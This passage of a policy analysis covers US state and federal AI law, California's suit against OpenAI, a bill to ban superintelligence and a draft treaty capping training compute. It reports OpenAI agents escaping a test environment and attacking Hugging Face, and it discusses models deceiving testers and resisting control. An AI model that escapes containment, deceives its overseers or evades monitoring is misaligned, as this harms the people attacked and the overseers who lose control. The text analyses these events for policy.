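Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, a rule called preemption. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. On 11 December President Trump instead used Executive Order 14365 to direct the Attorney General to set up a litigation team solely to fight state AI laws. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some federal broadband money.

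An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but it can pressure legislators. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against the original. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that in July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a policy statement in which it argued that federal regulation already overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, replied that the agency had no such authority.

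Congress does have that authority. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft in June that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which also uses the 10^26 threshold. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of SB 53 and similar laws.

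Industry groups want one national standard. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. Its president, Matt Schruers, argued at a debate in December that inconsistent rules would hurt smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That complaint is fair for broad state AI laws, but SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. At the same debate, Fiefia objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI", but he accepted that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

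In November Trahan proposed a compromise called floor preemption, which would preserve state laws stricter than the federal one. If Congress gave developers seven days to report an incident, the federal law would override California's 15-day rule but not New York's 72-hour rule. Comparing whole laws would be harder, because one might have stricter deadlines and the other better protection for whistleblowers. The Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, which may help the compromise. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, nevertheless expect that states may still move faster than Congress.

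### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

No penalty under SB 53 is known, and California's largest enforcement action over frontier AI so far relies on older law. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, investigated, subpoenaed OpenAI around the end of September and sued it on 16 November.

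California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

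The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition law and its law of public nuisance, not SB 53. The state could still use SB 53, because the unfair competition law covers business practices that violate other statutes. But the attack may not have been a "critical safety incident". Most of that definition requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and none is known to have occurred. The remaining part covers a model that deceives its developer to evade its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test, so lawyers could dispute both conditions.

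SB 1047 would have been better suited to the attack. It would have required developers to report when a model acted without a user's request, or when its technical controls suffered a critical failure, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. It would also have entitled Bonta to the unredacted safety protocol and audit report. As it is, he complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

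The FRONTIER Act would leave generally applicable state law in place, so California could probably still bring a case like this one under its older laws even if Congress overrode SB 53's rules for frontier developers.

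## The Sanders and Casar bill to ban superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. The bill goes further than California's laws, which do not forbid any kind of system outright. Neither house of Congress has voted on it.

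### What the bill would do

Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a reprint of the sponsors' press release, defines superintelligence as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". The definition also covers AI that could destroy or disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the federal government. The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying such a system.

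Three weeks earlier, Sanders and Casar had started with a wider definition in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It included AI that merely matched people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That would have covered AGI and perhaps some existing models.

The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the head of the new department would adjust the figure every year. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one, until the department was fully staffed and had issued its rules. People could apparently keep using models already on the market. But if a developer found that its released model gave good advice on making poisons, the pause,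 read literally, would stop it from retraining the model to refuse.

After the pause, developers would have to submit a plan before starting work and get approval before releasing a model, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions.

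A cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of experts, would enforce the bill. It could order a company to disconnect a system from the internet or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, and would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could be banned from the industry for ten years. Companies would risk a "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

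The Senate and House versions, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, remain in committee. On 3 November the Democrats won both houses. The next day Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who had helped introduce the House bill, called for the ban and the pause to top her party's agenda, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends in January, and Sanders intends to reintroduce his in the next, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. A Democratic majority makes hearings more likely, but President Trump opposes mandatory licences for new models and could veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house.

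### Why restrict the making of a system

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon.

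People who want such a ban usually point out that some harms are irreversible. No payment can restore a population that has died or lost control of its future, so if even a small chance of such a harm is unacceptable, the law has to act before anyone builds the system.

A restriction on production also does not depend on anyone's ability to control the product. Once a model's weights are on thousands of computers, a court order against using it may achieve little, and a superintelligence might resist any order. Even a rule that took effect at release could be too late. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing, and the company took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office. Limits on use are still useful, because a model that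 seems harmless in a laboratory may be dangerous when it controls a power grid.

Supporters also think a ban is enforceable because so few organisations can build these systems. A single chip performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need almost 800 years to reach 10^25 operations. A developer therefore needs thousands of chips in a building with a large power supply, which inspectors can find. In March 2026 Sanders tried to use this bottleneck more directly with a bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), which would halt construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that Bannon also opposes data centres.

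The argument from scarcity is weaker at the bill's threshold. Reaching 10^25 operations takes 10,000 of those chips about a month and costs $14 million at $2 per chip-hour. Hundreds of companies could afford that, and better algorithms will let them do more with the same amount of computation. Inspectors could probably watch the few largest projects, but watching every project the bill covers would be much harder.

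The Statement's prohibition would end if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public accepted it, whereas Sanders and Casar's ban would last unless Congress repealed it. A permanent ban is hard to justify by safety alone, but Sanders also argues against letting a few billionaires replace humanity. He made this argument in an October column for The Atlantic, which Інше ТВ's *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026) summarised. He also objected to Elon Musk's description of people as a "biological bootloader" for digital superintelligence, and to Javier Milei's plan for "non-human corporations". These objections would apply even to a superintelligence that did exactly what its owners wanted.

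Sanders also cited figures showing that 73% of Americans fear AI could threaten human survival. A voter who shares that fear might still prefer compulsory testing to this bill. Some people in the industry support the bill. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games."

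### When a training run would break the law

The ban requires comparing a machine with "human" performance, which could mean the performance of an average adult, the best expert in each field, or a large team. A model might already outperform the average adult at most written tasks but do worse than the experts.

Whether a model exceeds people in "most" domains depends on how officials divide up human abilities. Suppose a model exceeds people only in mathematics. If mathematics is one of ten domains, the model is far from superintelligent. If officials split mathematics into ten domains and leave the other nine alone, the model exceeds people in ten of 19 domains, which is most of them.

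Under the other half of the definition, a court would have to rely on experts' inferences from smaller tests, because nobody can safely test directly whether a system could destroy humanity.

In a hypothetical example of how the rules would work, the department has opened, the pause is over, and a developer plans a training run of 4 × 10^26 operations over 100 days. Every ten days, the developer tests the model on 100 kinds of task. The department has decided that a model is superintelligent if it beats the best human experts at more than half of these tasks, which is a much more precise rule than the sponsors' definition.

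| Day | What happens | Has the developer broken the law? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training starts | Yes, if the department has not authorised it |
| 3 | The total passes 10^25 operations | No new breach, but the model is now an "advanced" system |
| 40 | The model lies to its testers | Possibly, because the ability to deceive humans is a precursor characteristic |
| 80 | The model beats experts at 50 tasks, up from 45 on day 70 | Not under the ban on superintelligence, but continuing looks reckless |
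| 82 | The model reaches 51 tasks between tests | Yes, although nobody knows it |
| 90 | A test shows 55 tasks | Yes, and the developer knows it |

Unauthorised training on day 1 is the easiest case to prove, because the prosecutor needs only the developer's plans and computer records. A developer could argue that it had no "advanced" system until day 3, but under that reading a duty to submit plans before development would have little effect.

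Proving a breach of the superintelligence ban is harder. The developer crossed the line on day 82 and found out eight days later. A prosecutor seeking a prison sentence would probably rely on the day 80 results, which showed that the model was about to cross it. Real progress may be much less even, and a sudden jump from 30 tasks to 60 would give the developer no such warning.

If the developer had stopped on day 80, a customer might still have pushed the model past 50 tasks by giving it more time to think. The model would then have become superintelligent without anyone changing its weights. The sponsors' first definition might have covered the model from the start, as a system that someone could "easily" modify.

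A court can sometimes act before a forbidden thing exists. For example, someone who buys explosives and starts to build a bomb can be guilty of an attempt. The bill's sponsors also want penalties for attempts to violate the ban. Prosecutors would normally have to prove the developer's intent. If a developer promised superintelligence by spring in an internal memo, that would be strong evidence, but another company doing identical training might say it only wanted a better programming assistant.

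The ban on precursors partly avoids this difficulty, because testers can look for particular abilities long before a system outperforms people at most tasks. Congress took a similar approach in 1994, when it banned certain semi-automatic rifles by name and others by features such as bayonet mounts. Manufacturers removed the features and sold very similar guns. AI developers might likewise train a model to pass the department's tests without removing the underlying ability.

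The list of precursors also seems to include abilities that existing systems have, since CICERO and some language models have already deceived people. If "deceive humans" has its ordinary meaning, the bill might ban products already on sale. If officials set a higher standard, they will have to say how much deception is too much. Either way, the rule on precursors would probably affect companies much sooner than the ban on superintelligence.

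### Lost benefits and a pause with no end date

After Ansari's post, a man who said he had terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider because AI-powered research might save his life. People die when a cure is delayed, just as they might from a dangerous system, even though nobody can identify in advance which patients the cure would have saved.

Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI, and says he too hopes for medical breakthroughs. Researchers could keep training specialised systems below the threshold. AlphaFold 2, the protein-structure program that helped win its creators a Nobel Prize, needed far fewer than 10^25 operations. This is only a partial answer, because some future discoveries may need larger, general-purpose models.

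A bigger weakness is that the pause could last indefinitely. It would end only when the department was fully staffed and had written its rules, so a president who refused to appoint officials, or a Congress that refused to fund them, could prolong it. After Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, the Senate took almost three years to confirm a director. A deadline would reduce this risk, but it would also encourage companies to obstruct the department until it passed.

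### China

Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". If American developers are nine months ahead of Chinese ones and stop for two years, they could end up 15 months behind.

Supporters of the ban answer that winning has no value if the winner cannot control what it has built. Sanders compares the situation to the Cold War, when Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. His bill directs the government to seek international agreements and use export controls.

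That is a good reason for both countries to avoid superintelligence, but the bill would also pause less powerful systems with military uses, and would do so before China had agreed to anything. Discussing this objection with reporters, Casar criticised voluntary commitments by companies, which does not answer the point about China. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi Jinping. A central question for the draft treaty on training runs is whether governments could verify such a deal.

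### Power over the industry

The new secretary could decide which companies may build advanced AI and order them to disable their systems. A president might use that power to reward friendly companies or punish critics. The New American, a conservative magazine, complained that the promised neutrality of another federal AI bill "depends on who defines it and who enforces it".

The sponsors reply that a few unelected executives already hold this power. Casar says advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". The federal government also licenses nuclear reactors and new medicines. But a drug regulator usually deals with one product at a time, while AI is becoming part of many industries. An abusive AI secretary could therefore do more damage. Fixed terms for officials, published reasons for decisions and quick appeals would help limit such abuse.

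The government might also build a superintelligence itself. The sponsors say the ban covers every "person or entity", but their summaries do not mention secret military projects. American courts presume that "person" in a statute does not include the government. Unless the ban clearly covered federal agencies, it could give the government a monopoly on superintelligence.

### Would the ban be constitutional?

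Congress can regulate interstate commerce, which almost certainly includes the AI industry. Companies would be more likely to challenge particular provisions than the whole bill.

Opponents of the bill could argue that training a model is a form of speech and that requiring permission for it is censorship. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. The government could defend a ban on dangerous capabilities in the same way.

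The criminal penalties are more vulnerable, because a criminal law must give people fair warning of what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that made judges estimate the risk of an imagined typical crime. A judge would face a similar problem in deciding whether an untested system could disempower humanity. The bill's recklessness requirement helps, because someone who knowingly ignored a serious risk cannot easily claim to have had no warning. A charge of training without authorisation would largely avoid the problem.

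Companies might also demand compensation. When Kansas banned the manufacture of alcohol, a brewer complained that his building had lost most of its value, and in *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887) the Supreme Court held that the state owed him nothing. That precedent favours the government if the ban only stops future training. A company that had to destroy a model it had built lawfully before the ban would have a better claim.

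### Hawley and Blumenthal's plan to test first

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a more cautious bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, in September 2025. It would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part, and any that deployed a system without complying would owe at least $1 million a day. According to Quiver Quantitative, the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

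This bill also defines superintelligence but does not ban it. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* describes systems that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human cognition across most domains, and potentially modify themselves to escape human control. A vague definition does less harm here because a mistake would lead to the wrong tests rather than a prison sentence. The test results could also help Congress write a clearer ban later.

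But Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would allow a developer to finish training a dangerous system before the government decided whether to allow its release. If the system could escape during testing, as OpenAI's agents did, the tests might reveal the danger only by causing the accident they were meant to prevent. Their approach therefore suits systems that people can still contain, while Sanders and Casar's is better if the first uncontainable system arrives with little warning. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has not left committee either.

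## A draft treaty to cap the size of AI training runs

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published a draft treaty that would stop all member countries from training large AI models. It is meant to solve a problem with national bans such as Sanders and Casar's, which would leave other countries free to carry on. The United States and China would lead the treaty, and inspectors would monitor nearly all of the members' AI chips. No government has adopted the draft.

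Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want a halt until researchers can build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe "the most likely outcome" if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Many experts put the chance of extinction closer to 10%, but Scher and colleagues think even that would justify the treaty. They concede that the political will for it does not exist.

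### What countries could still train

The draft sets its limits by training compute, like California's laws, but much lower.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Inspectors from both the US and China must approve the run in writing |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
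| Above 10^23, for further training of a model that predates the treaty | Forbidden |

The ceiling of 10^24 operations is a tenth of the level at which Sanders and Casar's pause would apply and a hundredth of California's threshold. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, so the treaty would prohibit another training run of that size. People could keep using existing models. A version that Scher and colleagues published in conference proceedings in July 2026 keeps the same thresholds.

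The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody can safely test for that, so the treaty presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. An inspector would only have to count operations, which avoids much of the difficulty with the definition in Sanders and Casar's bill.

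For a run in the middle band, a developer would have to show officials all its training code and data and use only approved techniques. Either inspector could refuse permission, so a Chinese official could block an American company's project, and vice versa. A council would govern the treaty. Its only initial members would be the United States and China, and each could veto any decision. A technical body under the council would run the inspections.

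### A register of chips

The treaty would cover any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, each country would have to find all such clusters on its territory, move them into declared facilities and give the technical body a register of their locations and serial numbers. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres would not have to move. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. Broken chips would still count until inspectors certified their destruction.

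Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing. They could install cameras, measure power use, and rerun a sample of the declared work to check that it matched. They could also restrict the cables between chips. Training needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so a data centre with slow cables could still run finished models for users but could not easily train a new one. If inspectors could not tell what a facility was doing, it would have to switch off its chips.

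New chips would be easier to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes a machine needed to produce them. Taiwan could not easily sign a treaty alongside China, but Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections under a special arrangement.

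### Five years, or two

The 16-chip threshold is low enough to make a forbidden training run slow. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, so 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10^16. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they do useful work 40% of the time, the cluster performs 6.3 × 10^15 operations a second and takes 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years, to reach 10^24 operations.

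Scher and colleagues calculated that reaching 10^24 operations would take two years. They assumed that the developer would use 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, and keep the chips busy 50% of the time. Their figure is the better guide to the treaty, because an 8-bit operation counts in full towards its training limits and developers already train models this way. Some newer chips can also use 4-bit numbers. The treaty's limit on a cluster's speed allows twice as many 4-bit operations per second as 8-bit ones, so a 4-bit run could reach 10^24 in about a year, if training works at that precision.

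Better algorithms would weaken the limit faster. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level every year. The table shows how long 16 H100s would take to match a model that needs 10^24 operations to train today, if that trend continued.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Time at 16 bits, 40% use | Time at 8 bits, 50% use |
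|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 5 years | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 20 months | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 7 months | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 10 weeks | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 23 days | 9 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 8 days | 3 days |

After a little over four years, the run would fall below 10^22 operations and need no approval. By then 10^24 operations would also achieve what takes 10^26 today. To keep the original level of protection, the treaty would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to five after one year and to one after two. After three years a single H100 would exceed the limit, and inspectors would have to start checking people's home computers.

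Faster chips would not change these times, because the limit is on computing power. A chip four times as fast as an H100 would count as four H100s. But a smuggler with faster chips would need fewer of them and less electricity, so an illegal cluster would be easier to hide.

### Forbidden research

The draft therefore restricts research as well as training. Nobody could work on making general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, on training it across scattered sites, or on designing better AI chips. Members would also have to stop people from teaching or publishing the forbidden work. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

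Governments would enforce this by interviewing researchers, tracking where they worked and placing auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. But they estimate that millions of people know the basics of AI, and accept that a small group with ordinary computers could escape notice. A single discovery can also make a large difference. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of normal progress.

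In the United States, a ban on publishing would also conflict with freedom of speech. Scher and colleagues point to the secrecy rules for nuclear weapons research, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether those rules are constitutional when applied to secrets that private citizens discover themselves. A treaty cannot override the Constitution, and this one would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

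If progress continued anyway, the technical body's director could lower the thresholds at once. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China accepted it.

### Chips that inspectors cannot find

A data centre with 100,000 H100s uses as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can see its power lines. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find clusters of 10,000 chips too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be hard to find. The treaty gives countries 120 days to register everything, but an appendix allows two years for the smallest clusters. On the paper's assumptions, 100 hidden chips could finish a forbidden run in 117 days, so they could complete six within the two years.

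Many chips have already disappeared from official records. Smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, by the paper's estimate. If inspectors found 99% of a million smuggled chips, the remaining 10,000 could still reach 10^24 operations in little more than a day and 10^26 in about four months. They would need at least seven megawatts of power, which might reveal them if they were in one place. But a government could spread them across military bases, where the draft allows lighter inspections to protect secrets.

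The draft allows inspections of suspicious sites at 24 hours' notice, up to 20 times a year in each country. But the council must approve each one unanimously, so China or the United States could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as their model, lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its own council votes to stop it.

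Each country would therefore rely heavily on its own spies and on whistleblowers, who would have a right to asylum. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledged that verifying compliance would be hard.

A government that openly broke the treaty could also use the registered chips. If it took over a data centre of 100,000 H100s, it could reach 10^26 operations in 12 days. Destroying all AI chips would delay this by years, but Scher and colleagues rejected that option because the world would lose the use of existing AI. They suggest that the United States and China could instead install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips. Neither country is likely to accept this while its hospitals or armed forces depend on those chips.

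### Countries that refuse to join

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years. Members would therefore refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to outsiders, while countries that joined could buy chips and use them under supervision. This gives most countries a reason to join, since few can make advanced chips themselves.

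A country that still tried to build superintelligence would face sanctions and then what the draft calls "Protective Actions", including sabotage, seizure of chips and air strikes. Any member with credible evidence could act, but it would have to keep the attack proportionate, explain it publicly, and not use it to take territory or overthrow a government. Countries could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but they would have to give up or disable their large chip clusters first, and members could still attack them if they resumed the work.

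The paper cites the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent. But Iran had no nuclear weapons. Bombing a data centre in China, Russia or the United States could start a nuclear war, so a threat to do so might not be believable. A false alarm is also more likely than with a uranium plant, because a data centre looks much the same whether it is training a model or running one.

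The draft asks members not to retaliate against a justified attack, but a government seems very unlikely to agree that an attack on it was justified. The council would review each attack afterwards, but its decisions must be unanimous, so the United States and China could each block a ruling against itself.

Scher and colleagues reply that countries already use force against weapons programmes and that explicit rules would make misuse of force less likely. They are probably right that governments convinced of a threat to everyone's survival would not rule out force. But a government that was not convinced would see the treaty as permission for two superpowers to bomb computers in other countries.

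### What the world would give up

The treaty would have greater downsides than a ban on superintelligence alone, because it would stop most improvement in general-purpose AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that people would lose useful technology, companies would lose money and the United States would lose its lead. Inspections could also expose secrets, and a government could abuse its new powers over researchers. Scher and colleagues think an uncontrolled race would concentrate power even more, since a handful of people might control the first superintelligence.

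Whether the treaty would do more good than harm depends mostly on the size of the extinction risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that better AI would prevent 1% of the world's 60 million deaths each year, and that the treaty would delay this by 20 years. The delay would lead to 12 million deaths. A 10% chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, so the treaty would save lives on balance even if it removed only a small part of that risk. If the chance of extinction were one in 1,000, the expected deaths would be eight million, and the treaty would do more harm than good. The comparison leaves out future generations, whose loss would make extinction much worse.

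Scher and colleagues argue that even someone who accepts the higher figure should not wait to stop until AI systems are clearly dangerous, because nobody can predict when that will be. Their treaty controls training much more tightly than the use of existing models. Once a model could do dangerous work such as improving AI by itself, inspectors would also have to monitor everything it was used for, which would be far more intrusive. In August 2025 they did not think existing models were obviously capable of this. AI companies have since become much more confident that they can automate AI research, so the treaty may already need stricter controls on use.

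### Nuclear weapons and the ozone layer

In June 1945 a group of scientists led by James Franck warned the American government of a nuclear arms race. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, came into force almost 25 years later. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer that protects people from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol, which restricts CFCs, took effect 14 and a half years later.

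| | Nuclear weapons | Ozone layer |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists' warning | June 1945 | June 1974 |
| Dramatic evidence | Hiroshima, August 1945 | Antarctic ozone hole, reported May 1985 |
| First international framework | Atomic energy agency, 1957 | Vienna Convention, signed March 1985 |
| Main treaty opened for signature | July 1968 | September 1987 |
| Main treaty in force | March 1970 | January 1989 |

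In May 2023 hundreds of AI experts and executives signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If a treaty took as long to follow that warning as the ozone treaty took to follow its own, it would arrive at the end of 2037, or in early 2048 if it took as long as the nuclear treaty.

Governments moved faster once they could see the damage to the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol took effect less than four years after scientists reported the hole. If the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 had the same effect, an AI treaty could be in force by early 2030. But at the rate given in Scher and colleagues' paper, the computing needed to reach a given ability would fall about fiftyfold in that time.

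The nuclear comparison supports inspections, because enriched uranium, like advanced chips, comes from a few large, expensive plants. But nuclear weapons are easier to police, since a bomb can't be copied over the internet and uranium leaves physical traces that inspectors can detect. Even so, inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme until after the Gulf War of 1991. The nuclear treaty also let five countries keep their weapons, and at least three countries outside it have acquired them too. Humanity has survived these failures, but MIRI thinks it might not survive a single superintelligence.

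The ozone treaty worked better, and it used trade restrictions against outsiders much as MIRI's draft would. However, chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, and no one knows of a safe substitute for superintelligence. Governments could also begin with partial cuts because the damage to the ozone layer was gradual. Scientists can detect cheating on the ozone treaty by measuring the air, but a secret training run leaves nothing similar to measure. In 2018, air measurements showed that emissions of one banned CFC had risen.

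### Preparing to slow down

Companies and governments are now trying much weaker measures. In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but it does not ask for a pause or propose a limit.

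The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that both companies welcomed the letter. The letter's vagueness helped it gain support. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, defended the request, arguing that people can support preparing to slow down without agreeing that it is time to do so.

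Some of that preparation would help MIRI's treaty too. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that reliable monitoring devices built into chips would take two to five years to develop. If governments started developing them now, inspectors might eventually be able to check chips remotely, though this would not commit any government to using the devices.

On 12 September Amodei went further in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for companies to slow the release of increasingly powerful tools (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). The news agency ANI reported that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators could discover that a company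 was breaking its promises, but they would have no power over a competitor that hadn't made any.

Two weeks later the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. The United States called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), which is misleading because President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

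The channel will be useful only if companies report incidents to their governments. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consulting firm, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need domestic rules for reporting serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which incidents to share. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

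By 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the work had begun. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Both governments had promised another round of talks by the end of November, but no public account of one is known. They have announced no measures that would limit training runs or register chips.

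Scher and colleagues included hotlines among the first steps towards their treaty. The two countries would later disclose their data centres and give notice of large training runs, and only then negotiate limits. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force almost seven years later.

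## The EU AI Act and the time it took to apply

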